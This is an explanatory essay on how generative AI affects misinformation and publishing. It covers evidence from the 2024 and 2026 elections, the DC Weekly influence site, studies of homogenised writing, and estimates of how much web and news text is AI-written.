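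A second reply concerns agents. In 2023 a footnote called the possibility that chatbots might befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation "entirely speculative". By 2025 the subject had its own section. Simon and Altay answer with research on couples, who mostly choose partners with similar politics and do little to change each other's views. They question why a chatbot would succeed where a spouse doesn't, and add that platforms frequently detect large influence operations. The comparison with couples works for AI companions, but it has less bearing on the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear, which would pose as many independent people. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, points to another way cheap content can help with distribution. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes her as arguing that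 operators can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past moderation.

The most awkward case for the sceptics came in October 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy. They were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An operation like this doesn't need a network of fake accounts, because a story that an editor accepts gets the outlet's readers and some of its reputation. Good writing therefore helped distribute the stories, although small outlets may have brought few readers, and a patient human forger could have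 done the same more slowly.

The third reply is that the evidence from 2023 concerns weaker models. It is the least convincing of the three, because most of the argument is about readers' limited time and existing loyalties, which newer models don't change. The reply has some force against the part about personalisation, which did depend on what models could do then.

Other critics accept that 2024 passed without disaster but explain it differently. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote rather than attack, to limit legal risk and damage to their reputations. The paper contrasts this with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including the one in the 2023 article. The difference matters for forecasts because attention will still be scarce at the next election, but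 laws and the reputational risks of using AI can change before then. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise warn against mistaking the success of 2024 for stability.

### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and many observers expected AI to disrupt those elections. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that it would not. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), they examined every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED and judged that 39 of the 78 were not meant to deceive. Candidates had translated their speeches, for example, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to make similar content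 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

Their estimate shows that AI was not essential to any of these fakes, but it is weaker evidence about volume. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans magician needed 20 minutes and $1 to clone Joe Biden's voice for a robocall that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The difference between $1 and $300 hardly matters for a single stunt, but 10,000 fakes would cost $10,000 at the lower price and $3 million at the higher one. The database may also have many gaps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and reporters are more likely to notice a president's cloned voice than a machine-written article.

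Simon and Altay collected other counts from Meta; the fact-checkers at Logically Facts; the News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the American election; the Alan Turing Institute in Britain; and the researchers Garimella and Chauchard, who studied WhatsApp in India.

| Who counted | What they examined | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during elections worldwide | Under 1% |
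| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| News Literacy Project | Examples of misinformation about the US election | About 6% |
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral messages out of 2 million on WhatsApp | About 1% |
| Alan Turing Institute | Confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 in the UK general election, 11 in the EU and French elections together |

None of these figures measures how many people saw AI content. The first two depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine, and every count except perhaps Meta's, whose method is less clear, depends on somebody recognising AI content, which is a serious problem for text. Williams and colleagues found that British participants mistook the output of most models for human writing more than half the time, and fact-checkers have no obvious way to do much better with a short article. The Indian study has the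 best starting point, because Garimella and Chauchard began with messages that people had forwarded.

Still, all the counts show far less misinformation from AI than from older methods. Even if AI's true share were three times each percentage in the table, older methods would account for more than four fifths of the misinformation. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI content. Two of the biggest falsehoods in the last weeks of the American campaign were about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to two hurricanes. AI did not drive the spread of either, according to Bruce Schneier, a security expert cited by PolitiFact.

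### The midterms of 2026

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI on a large scale and often in public view. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 midterm advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. Its September report, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), lists at least 164, worth just under $80 million. Xinhua reported 220 advertisements and more than $137 million in spending by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, cites a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

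The Wesleyan Media Project found its cases by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having staff look for signs of AI in the advertisements they were already tracking. It certainly missed some, because no federal law requires a disclaimer. In September, 69% of the advertisements it had identified had no disclaimer. Part of the growth since 2024 may also come from people looking harder.

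Not all of these advertisements were misinformation, since the count includes ordinary advertisements with some AI enhancement. Others showed candidates in lifelike scenes that never happened. PolitiFact describes a series about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, in which he appears to declare that Jesus was "a radical feminist".

This weakens one part of the sceptics' case. Simon and Altay had argued that campaigns' habits and lack of know-how would restrict them to dull uses such as drafting emails, and that AI persuasion was too rare in 2024 to have had much effect. Neither point applies to 2026. But campaigns paid the $187 million to promote the advertisements, which fits the view that the money goes to distribution. The sum is also only a little over 1% of the $15 billion spent on the whole 2024 cycle. And if 754 conventional advertisements barely move a voter, there is no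 obvious reason for AI ones to do much better.

Less is known about false claims outside advertising. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) gives NewsGuard's count of 32 false claims about the midterms, which had appeared 432 times on 12 platforms by 26 October. The count doesn't separate out AI content, so it can't show whether AI's share was still as low as in 2024.

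Researchers did measure the fourth worry, about models' own mistakes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Kevin Greene of Princeton audited answers to questions about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible, and found most accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If each of those adults asked one such question, between 0.4% and 0.6% of all adults would have received a wrong answer. The share could be higher, because many people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about 40% of voters had received election details from an AI search summary. At the same error rate, 2% to 3% of voters would have seen something wrong, although some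 of them would have found the right answer elsewhere before voting.

### Why an effect can be real and invisible

Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay point out that distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling could explain both the result and the recording's popularity. Nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the recording.

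An experiment can supply the missing comparison, but small effects require enormous experiments. Suppose researchers divide voters at random into two equal groups, show AI content to one of them, and compare how many in each group vote for a candidate with about half the vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 3.92 / *d*²

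people. For a difference of five percentage points (*d* = 0.05), that is about 1,570 people in each group. For a difference of 0.2 points (*d* = 0.002) it is 980,000, or nearly 2 million in total, which is about the size of the advertising trial described above.

A shift of 0.2 points can still decide an election. Among 5 million voters, that is 10,000 people, and if they all switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 20,000 votes. Comparing the result with the polls would not reveal the shift, because polls often miss by several points.

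How much we learn from seeing no effect depends on how likely we were to see one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers would notice a five-point effect 90% of the time and a 0.2-point effect 2% of the time, and that they never raise a false alarm. If they notice nothing, the odds of a five-point effect relative to no effect fall to a tenth of their earlier value, while the odds of a 0.2-point effect fall by only 2%. So seeing no effect in 2024 is good evidence against the catastrophe some people predicted, but almost no evidence against a small effect. Simon and Altay similarly think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

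AI content can also do harm without changing who wins an election. Turing Institute researchers found no evidence that it had meaningfully affected the British or European results, but they found people using it to incite hatred against politicians.

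## Whether generative models widen or narrow what is published

Both sides of the dispute over elections judge generative models by the falsehoods they add. Others also count the honest work that people could not otherwise publish. With a language model, a volunteer newsletter can cover council meetings, a charity can publish its advice in four languages, and a nurse who writes poor English can send a readable article to an English-language paper. Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023) quotes Sébastien Martin, a professor of operations at Northwestern University, who thinks AI can "bring more people into something that they could not do before".

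People who hold this view object to rules against content just because AI wrote it, since those rules would silence honest users along with propagandists. Even a perfect detector would show only that a model wrote a text, and a model can write a true story as easily as a false one.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a country has 100 news outlets, 5 of which publish falsehoods. Generative models lower the cost of publishing, and 80 more outlets open, 55 that are honest and 25 that publish falsehoods. The country could admit all the new outlets, block them all, or use a rule that blocks 80% of the false ones and, by mistake, 20% of the honest ones.

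| | Honest outlets | False outlets | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap generation | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| After, with no rule | 150 | 30 | 17% |
| After, with all newcomers kept out | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| After, with the selective rule | 139 | 10 | 7% |

Without a rule, the number of honest outlets rises by 58% and the number of false ones rises sixfold. Someone who clicks on links at random is worse off, since one outlet in six is now false instead of one in twenty, but someone who wants news of a small town and can judge a source is better off. Keeping out all new outlets restores the old share of falsehood but excludes 55 honest outlets, more than two for every false one. The table leaves out reach, so false outlets could account for far less, or more, than 17% of what people read.

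The argument holds only if making writing easier leads honest people to publish who would not have otherwise, and if what they publish differs from what was already there.

### Who publishes more

The largest body of evidence on access comes from science, where many authors write in a second language. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They then tracked each author's output from the first abstract that looked machine-assisted and compared it with that of similar scientists who showed no sign of using a model.

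Scholars' output rose by 36% to 60% after they adopted generative models, depending on the repository. The rise was 43% to 89% for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Adopters also cited a wider range of earlier work. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were somewhat newer and no better known.

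Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Scientists may take up a model just when they have several papers to finish, and the detector misses people who edit heavily. The study also follows authors who were already publishing, so it is evidence that the tools help second-language writers publish more, but only indirect evidence that the tools bring in new second-language writers.

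Easier writing has also made good prose a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers written without a model, but with a worse chance among assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge by the prose will judge by the author's reputation and university, which would hurt the newcomers whom the tools had helped. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 21.36 million abstracts in *Large language models reshape the language of science* and found a sharp turn in 2024 towards harder words and simpler sentences, strongest among scholars in non-native English settings. They suggest that models may let more people write science while making it harder for the public to read.

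Existing small news outlets have also taken up AI tools. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports the results of running opinion articles through three AI detectors. The share of AI-modified text grew from late 2022 in every type of outlet, most of all at local and college papers. Vocabulary and readability improved, particularly at smaller organisations, but the articles named fewer people, places and organisations. Better prose doesn't make up for that loss at a local paper, whose readers want to know who did what and where.

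### What happened when a petition site added AI

In October 2023 Change.org, the largest online petition service, gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Australians got it eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay to test the tool's effect more directly, separating it from everything else that was changing. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had the tool.

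The number of people writing petitions did not grow. Participation trends had differed too much between countries for a comparison with Australia, so Corpus and colleagues forecast the number from earlier years, and the actual figure fell within the forecast's margin of error. This is evidence against the idea that easier drafting brings in people who would otherwise stay silent. But petitions were already free to post and typically ran to only 110 words, far less than a newspaper requires, so the work of writing probably kept few people out. The site also doesn't pay people to post, which may be why the tool did not bring large numbers of junk petitions either.

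The median length of the petitions rose by 54 words, or 49%, and independent raters thought they were better written and more persuasive. Yet the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked local substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have done less to promote petitions they had hardly written.

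The vocabulary within each petition became more varied, but the average similarity between two petitions rose by 23% on the researchers' measure, from 0.240 to about 0.296. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where people had mostly used plain ones such as "stop" and "let".

### A measure that responds to length

The rise in similarity fits the results of earlier experiments. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes one of the first, in which Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone or with a model. Essays written with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were more alike and less varied in wording and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises two more. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made short stories individually better but more similar to each other. Anderson and colleagues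 found that people who brainstormed with a model also produced more similar ideas, although each person felt more productive.

Most such studies measure similarity in the same way. A program called an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The similarity of two texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows,

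sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers average this over all pairs of texts.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that text length can distort measures of how alike texts are. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. To test the measure, Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each one to its first 10 words and, separately, to its first 150. With one widely used encoder, the average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. That difference is eight times the effect Liu had reported, even though both versions came from the same comments. When they replaced every comment in the original data with a random one of similar length, 81%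 of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

Liu and Shu then rated how exposed 31 other studies were to this error. They listed the petition study among those at risk, since petitions became 50% longer as the tool arrived. The comparison with Australia doesn't remove the problem, because the tool lengthened petitions only where people could use it. However, length had little effect on one of the three encoders that Liu and Shu tried. The 23% could therefore be partly an effect of length, but finding out how much would require a new analysis of the petitions.

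Doshi and Hauser's story experiment held up better. Liu and Shu re-analysed its 293 stories with three encoders, and with each one the stories written with an AI idea were more alike. With the most troublesome encoder, the effect was weaker and of borderline significance after they adjusted for length. We can therefore be fairly confident that suggestions from a model make people's stories more alike, but less confident that whole websites have converged since ChatGPT.

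### Wording and ideas

More similar prose would matter little if people still used it to say different things. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared arguments directly. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates and had five leading models answer the same questions. Another model then judged whether two essays in a debate made substantially the same main argument, and it agreed with human checkers 93% of the time.

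About 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or cultural differences. Asking a model for a diverse set of essays helped, but a typical model's essays still covered only about half of the human arguments. Arguments made by only one person were the hardest to recover, even with all five models' answers combined.

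The gap is probably smaller in ordinary publishing. Editors of a debate page look for contributors who disagree, so the human figure is likely to be high, and the 3.4% comes from one representative argument per model, which hides the variation among each model's answers. More importantly, nobody edited the models' essays. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches. Half could use a chatbot, and separately, half would earn a bonus for originality rather than for quality. The chatbot's complete drafts were very alike, but people changed them a good deal, and their final texts were much closer in variety to unaided writing. Rewarding originality added more variety, although the gain was statistically clear only for the pitches. On most measures, the assisted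 texts were still more alike than the unaided ones.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, suggests that work converges in the choices people leave to a model. The evidence comes from 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online coding contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long favored 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026. Variable names and routine steps also grew more alike, but Burtch found no comparable convergence in the methods used to solve the problem. The proposed reason is that contestants choose the method themselves and leave the rest to the model.

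Contestants have a strong reason to try something different, so contests may be a favourable case for diversity. Even so, contests with more AI-written code showed slightly more similar methods on one of the two measures. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) argues the opposite, that homogenisation is a structural property of current models and affects more than the surface of the text. The two findings are compatible if the explanation is right, because a model that writes an essay from only a question chooses the argument as well as the wording.

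For news, this implies that much depends on who gathers the material. A newsletter that has a model write up council meetings still supplies its own facts, while a content farm that asks for an article on a popular subject leaves the facts, the angle and the wording to the model. For second-language writers, losing their own wording can be personal. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that having a model rewrite researchers' abstracts weakened the traces of their native languages more than those traces had faded since models came into use. Some writers use the tool to remove these traces, but others would miss them as part of their voice.

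These experiments cannot show whether models narrow publishing overall, because everyone in them writes something, with or without AI. They measure how much variety each writer loses and leave out people who would have written nothing without AI. In the invented example, the number of honest outlets rises from 95 to 150. If outlets never duplicated one another's work, total variety would still grow unless each one contributed over 37% less distinct material than before.

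Kellogg Insight describes a mathematical model by Martin and two colleagues in which people with common tastes accept the AI's output, people with less common tastes edit it, and those with the rarest tastes do the work themselves. The output is less varied than people's tastes, and it becomes more uniform with each generation of AI that trains on it. This model has the same gap, because everyone in it publishes from the start.

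### Random sampling and factual error

Asking for variety is one way to get more of it from a model. Another is to make its choices more random, which can conflict with accuracy. A language model gives each possible next word a score *z*, and the probability of choosing word *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*τ*)

where *τ* (tau) is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of Australia and scores Canberra 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0. At a temperature of 0.5 it picks a wrong city 13% of the time, at 1 it does so 33% of the time, and at 2, 49%. If it had the first two scores the wrong way round, though, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would make the right answer more likely, from 12% to 31%. As *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out, a low temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot supply knowledge that the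 model lacks.

At ordinary temperature settings, the conflict between variety and accuracy is mild. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent models on 1,094 questions and found that moving between temperatures of 0 and 1 changed the share of complete answers by less than half a percentage point. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) had 35 models answer questions about documents they were given. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models invented fewer answers at higher settings. Errors should become more common at more extreme temperatures. Variety can also be increased without raising the temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 gave answers about as varied as models reasoning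 in English at 2.

### What journalists hand over

Journalists make a similar distinction between the choices they keep and those they leave to AI. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals, most of them in Germany and the rest in China and Malaysia. The interviewees were mostly willing to let AI change a story's length, language or tone, but wanted to keep control of its facts and meaning. They saw gains in access, such as simpler versions of stories for people learning the language. They also described or expected automated bulletins in minority languages, for which broadcasters have few staff.

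In practice, it is difficult to change an article's form without changing its meaning. Yu and colleagues had models adapt 12 articles for five kinds of reader and checked which essential facts, qualifications and pieces of context survived. The main idea always did, but only about 75% of the essential information did. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that by about five percentage points. With Google's Gemini, about a third of the essential points found in the versions for language learners and specialists appeared in only one of the two. One report can therefore become many versions that seem varied but each contain less of the original's information.

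Generative models can also narrow what is published by missing sources during research, which an editor can't see from the finished article. A journalist in China told the researchers that her AI tool could not find Arabic material on a Middle Eastern foundation or read the WeChat accounts where many Chinese companies publish their news. On a subject she had covered before, it returned her own articles. The researchers also asked three systems an open question whose answer was in a publicly available German investigation. Two failed to find the figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly once they had the page's address.

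These cases illustrate how sources go missing, but they don't show how often it happens, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary search engine would have done better. One interviewee thought AI might widen the range of sources, because journalists tend to call the same experts. But most interviewees treated gaps in their own tools as accuracy problems to fix with better instructions, and did not connect them with the diversity of the news.

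### DC Weekly

Varied content can also help disguise false stories. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, had a professional design, a steady supply of new articles and a staff of journalists who did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation, which used it to make invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, look like American reporting. One story claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress.

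Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site's archive in *Generative Propaganda*, which shares its title with the paper on influencers and political consultants. They had downloaded nearly every post before the exposure, and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, DC Weekly copied its articles almost word for word from a few sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. From then on its wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other sites published the same day. One article contained a leftover note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

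Rewriting articles with a language model gave the operators a wider choice of material. When they could only copy, they needed sources that already had the slant they wanted. Now they could take articles from Fox News, or translate them from Russian state media, and add the slant afterwards. Notes the model left in some articles show that they wanted a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO, and a favourable one towards Republicans. They also had AI score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

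After the site began using AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the switch out of the comparison because the site had slowed down then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase. Most of the extra articles were probably background, because invented stories about Ukraine look less like propaganda on a site that also covers crime, Congress and foreign wars, as a newspaper would.

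To measure breadth, the researchers used a statistical method that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics. The average entropy of these mixtures rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 after, equivalent to going from about 1.3 equally weighted topics per article to about 1.6. The researchers take this as a sign that the site covered more topics. The calculation doesn't quite show that, because averaging the entropy within each article measures how mixed a typical article is.

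Breadth within articles and breadth across a site can be very different. If a site covers all 28 topics equally but each article covers only one, the average entropy per article is 0, while the entropy of the whole site is ln 28, or 3.33. If every article on a second site is half about Ukraine and half about crime, the average and the site-wide entropy are both 0.69. By the averaged measure, the site with 2 topics looks more varied than the site with 28. The researchers also fitted the topics separately for the periods before and after the switch, so the two sets of 28 topics are not the same.

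Their second analysis suggests that the topics shifted as much as they broadened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for international news also rose, while the score for domestic American news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The attack on Israel on 7 October explains some of this, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. The wider set of sources is better evidence of breadth than either analysis.

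More output did not make the articles less convincing. The researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and included 880 of these readers in the analysis. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Professional writers wrote the copied articles, so rewriting them reduced their persuasiveness little or not at all, at least on this subject.

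AI's share of the growth is less certain. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators hired staff, received more money or changed their plans at the same time, and the slowdown just before the switch suggests something else was going on. The archive also doesn't show how many people read the additional articles. The operators seem to have been satisfied with the method. In the months after the BBC's report, sites that worked in the same way appeared under the names of newspapers in other American cities. A simple count of publishers would include them all.

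## How much AI-generated misinformation there is, and who makes it

DC Weekly more than doubled its output after it began using a language model, but one site isn't enough to tell whether false content has grown overall. People often conflate three quantities that can differ enormously: how many web pages AI has written, how many of those pages are false, and how many AI-generated falsehoods fact-checkers handle. A roofing contractor's AI-written description of its services adds to the number of AI pages without misinforming anybody. A fact-checking team that can handle 60 claims a month will publish about 60 checks whether the internet holds a million falsehoods or ten million.

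### AI-written pages on the web

The most thorough estimate of AI writing on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They used Common Crawl, an archive that regularly copies pages from the public web. They drew about 20,000 sites from each of 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026, then took random pages from each site, 5.1 million pages in all. Because a plain random sample would contain very few pages from the web's most important sites, they sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other sites that link to it, and took every site in the top tier. They then weighted the results to match the whole archive.

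In August 2026, about 24% of the pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. Almost none did before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

These figures depend on detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones. If *a* is the true share of AI pages, the detector flags

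*q* = *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

of all pages, and rearranging gives

*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Visokay and colleagues measured *f* on scans from before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, an open version of a product called Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. A newer commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, which supports the assumption that the open version's flags were errors and not early AI text. They measured *s* on text known to be written by models, and the open version caught about 72% of the English text. If it flags 27% of English pages, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or 33%. The full model makes this correction separately for many kinds of page and adds a second detector for English. Its estimate for English-only pages in August 2026 is 32.8%, which may be a little low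 because the two detectors tend to miss the same texts.

The estimate for pages without English, 17.0%, is much less reliable. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages, and the test collection used models from 2023 and contained no French, Spanish or Japanese. The true share is below 17% if the detector catches a larger share than that on real pages, but above 17% if newer models are harder to detect.

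Most of the growth in AI text has been on sites that few others link to. The two least-linked tiers contain 99% of all sites and about 70% of the pages, and account for 79% of the increase since the end of 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. In the lowest tier, 27.5% of pages contain AI text, compared with 11.6% in the top tier, which includes Harvard and the Financial Times. The share is 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses.

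Much of the new text is therefore probably ordinary commercial prose. Visokay and colleagues did not check whether any of it is true, and their count includes both pages that a model wrote alone and pages that a person wrote and a model polished. Their figures leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, sites that block crawlers, and most of social media.

Visokay and colleagues cite an earlier result from Graphite that doesn't fit easily with the acceleration. Graphite found that AI's share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. AI's share of all pages can still rise as new pages join older ones that people wrote, but the rise should slow down. The recent growth might come mostly from pages that aren't articles.

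### AI in newsrooms

Newspapers use less AI text than the web as a whole. Russell and colleagues audited 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. Roughly 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets, according to a summary by Visokay and colleagues.

*Echoes of Automation* covers a longer period, from early 2020 to November 2024, and includes about 16,800 opinion articles from 25 outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada, and about 21,500 articles from local newspapers, television and radio. It counted an article as AI-written only if at least two of the three detectors flagged it. By that measure, after ChatGPT's release, fully AI-written opinion articles became about ten times as common in local outlets and almost nine times as common in college papers, while the major outlets changed least.

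These multiples start from a base near zero, and the sample contained only 301 college articles for 2024. The researchers had tested the detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, and the detectors correctly classified between 97.0% and 99.96% of them as human-written. That is a good test for false alarms, but it can't measure misses because no model wrote any of those articles. Requiring two detectors to agree makes false alarms rarer but misses more AI-generated text. Even so, some of the flagged broadcast and radio items were weather forecasts and subscription advertisements that probably came from older templates.

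### AI-written pages that are false

Nobody has a comparable estimate for false AI-written pages, because AI detectors don't measure whether a text is true. Researchers instead classify whole sites, as they did before generative models. Hanley and Durumeric used this approach in an early study of mainstream and misinformation sites. According to *Echoes of Automation*, they found that AI-modified articles were increasing on mainstream sites and that the rates were particularly high on misinformation sites. But an AI-written article on a misinformation site may still be a true story that the operators rewrote to fill the page.

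NewsGuard has kept the longest-running count of AI content sites. Its *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 "AI content farms" as of 17 March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, NewsGuard counts a site if AI produced a substantial part of its content, the site does not disclose this, and its layout suggests that people wrote the articles. Pangram's detector picks out candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove false alarms.

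The list measures undisclosed AI publishing, which only partly overlaps with misinformation because none of these criteria concerns truth. It includes a site that uses AI to rewrite agency reports accurately under invented bylines, but not one that discloses that AI wrote its false stories.

The list is also an unreliable measure of growth, because the increase from 49 sites to 3,006 combines real growth with a better search method and a different definition. NewsGuard counted the first 49 sites, in seven languages, in April 2023. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* reports that analysts found them by searching for phrases that chatbots often produce. MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation* reports a later count of 150, which covered sites that AI had mostly or entirely written "with little or no human oversight".

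NewsGuard puts the recent pace at 300 to 500 new sites a month. The list more than doubled in the year before it reached 3,006 sites, but even growing from zero to 3,006 in a year would have meant an average of only about 250 new sites a month. Either growth had sped up considerably by early 2026, or the new detector was finding sites that had existed for some time.

The true number of AI news sites is probably much higher than NewsGuard's total. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes an investigator who has identified more than 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is large enough to treat NewsGuard's figure as a minimum.

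Even 15,000 sites are a small part of the AI-written web. An average Common Crawl scan contains about 1.6 billion pages long enough to test, and the 24% that are AI-written come to about 380 million. If each of the French sites had 1,000 pages in the archive (an invented figure), they would account for 15 million pages, or 4% of the AI-written total.

### What fact-checkers see

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those it published in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). In October 2026, its *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The Indian fact-checker Alt News made 39 checks of AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up from seven in 2024, according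 to its *Year in review*. In 10 of the 39 cases, politicians, parties or media outlets had spread the material as real.

Full Fact's three figures don't fit together as a steady rise. The charity published a little over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, about 63 a month. If October 2025 was an average month, its 27 AI-related checks were about 43% of the output, well above the "nearly a quarter" of a year later. October may have been unusual, since Full Fact partly attributes the number to a large volume of false claims about personal freedoms. The definitions may also differ, because the earlier figure includes every check in which staff suspected that AI played a part. Full Fact warned in 2025 that it was not trying to measure the change rigorously.

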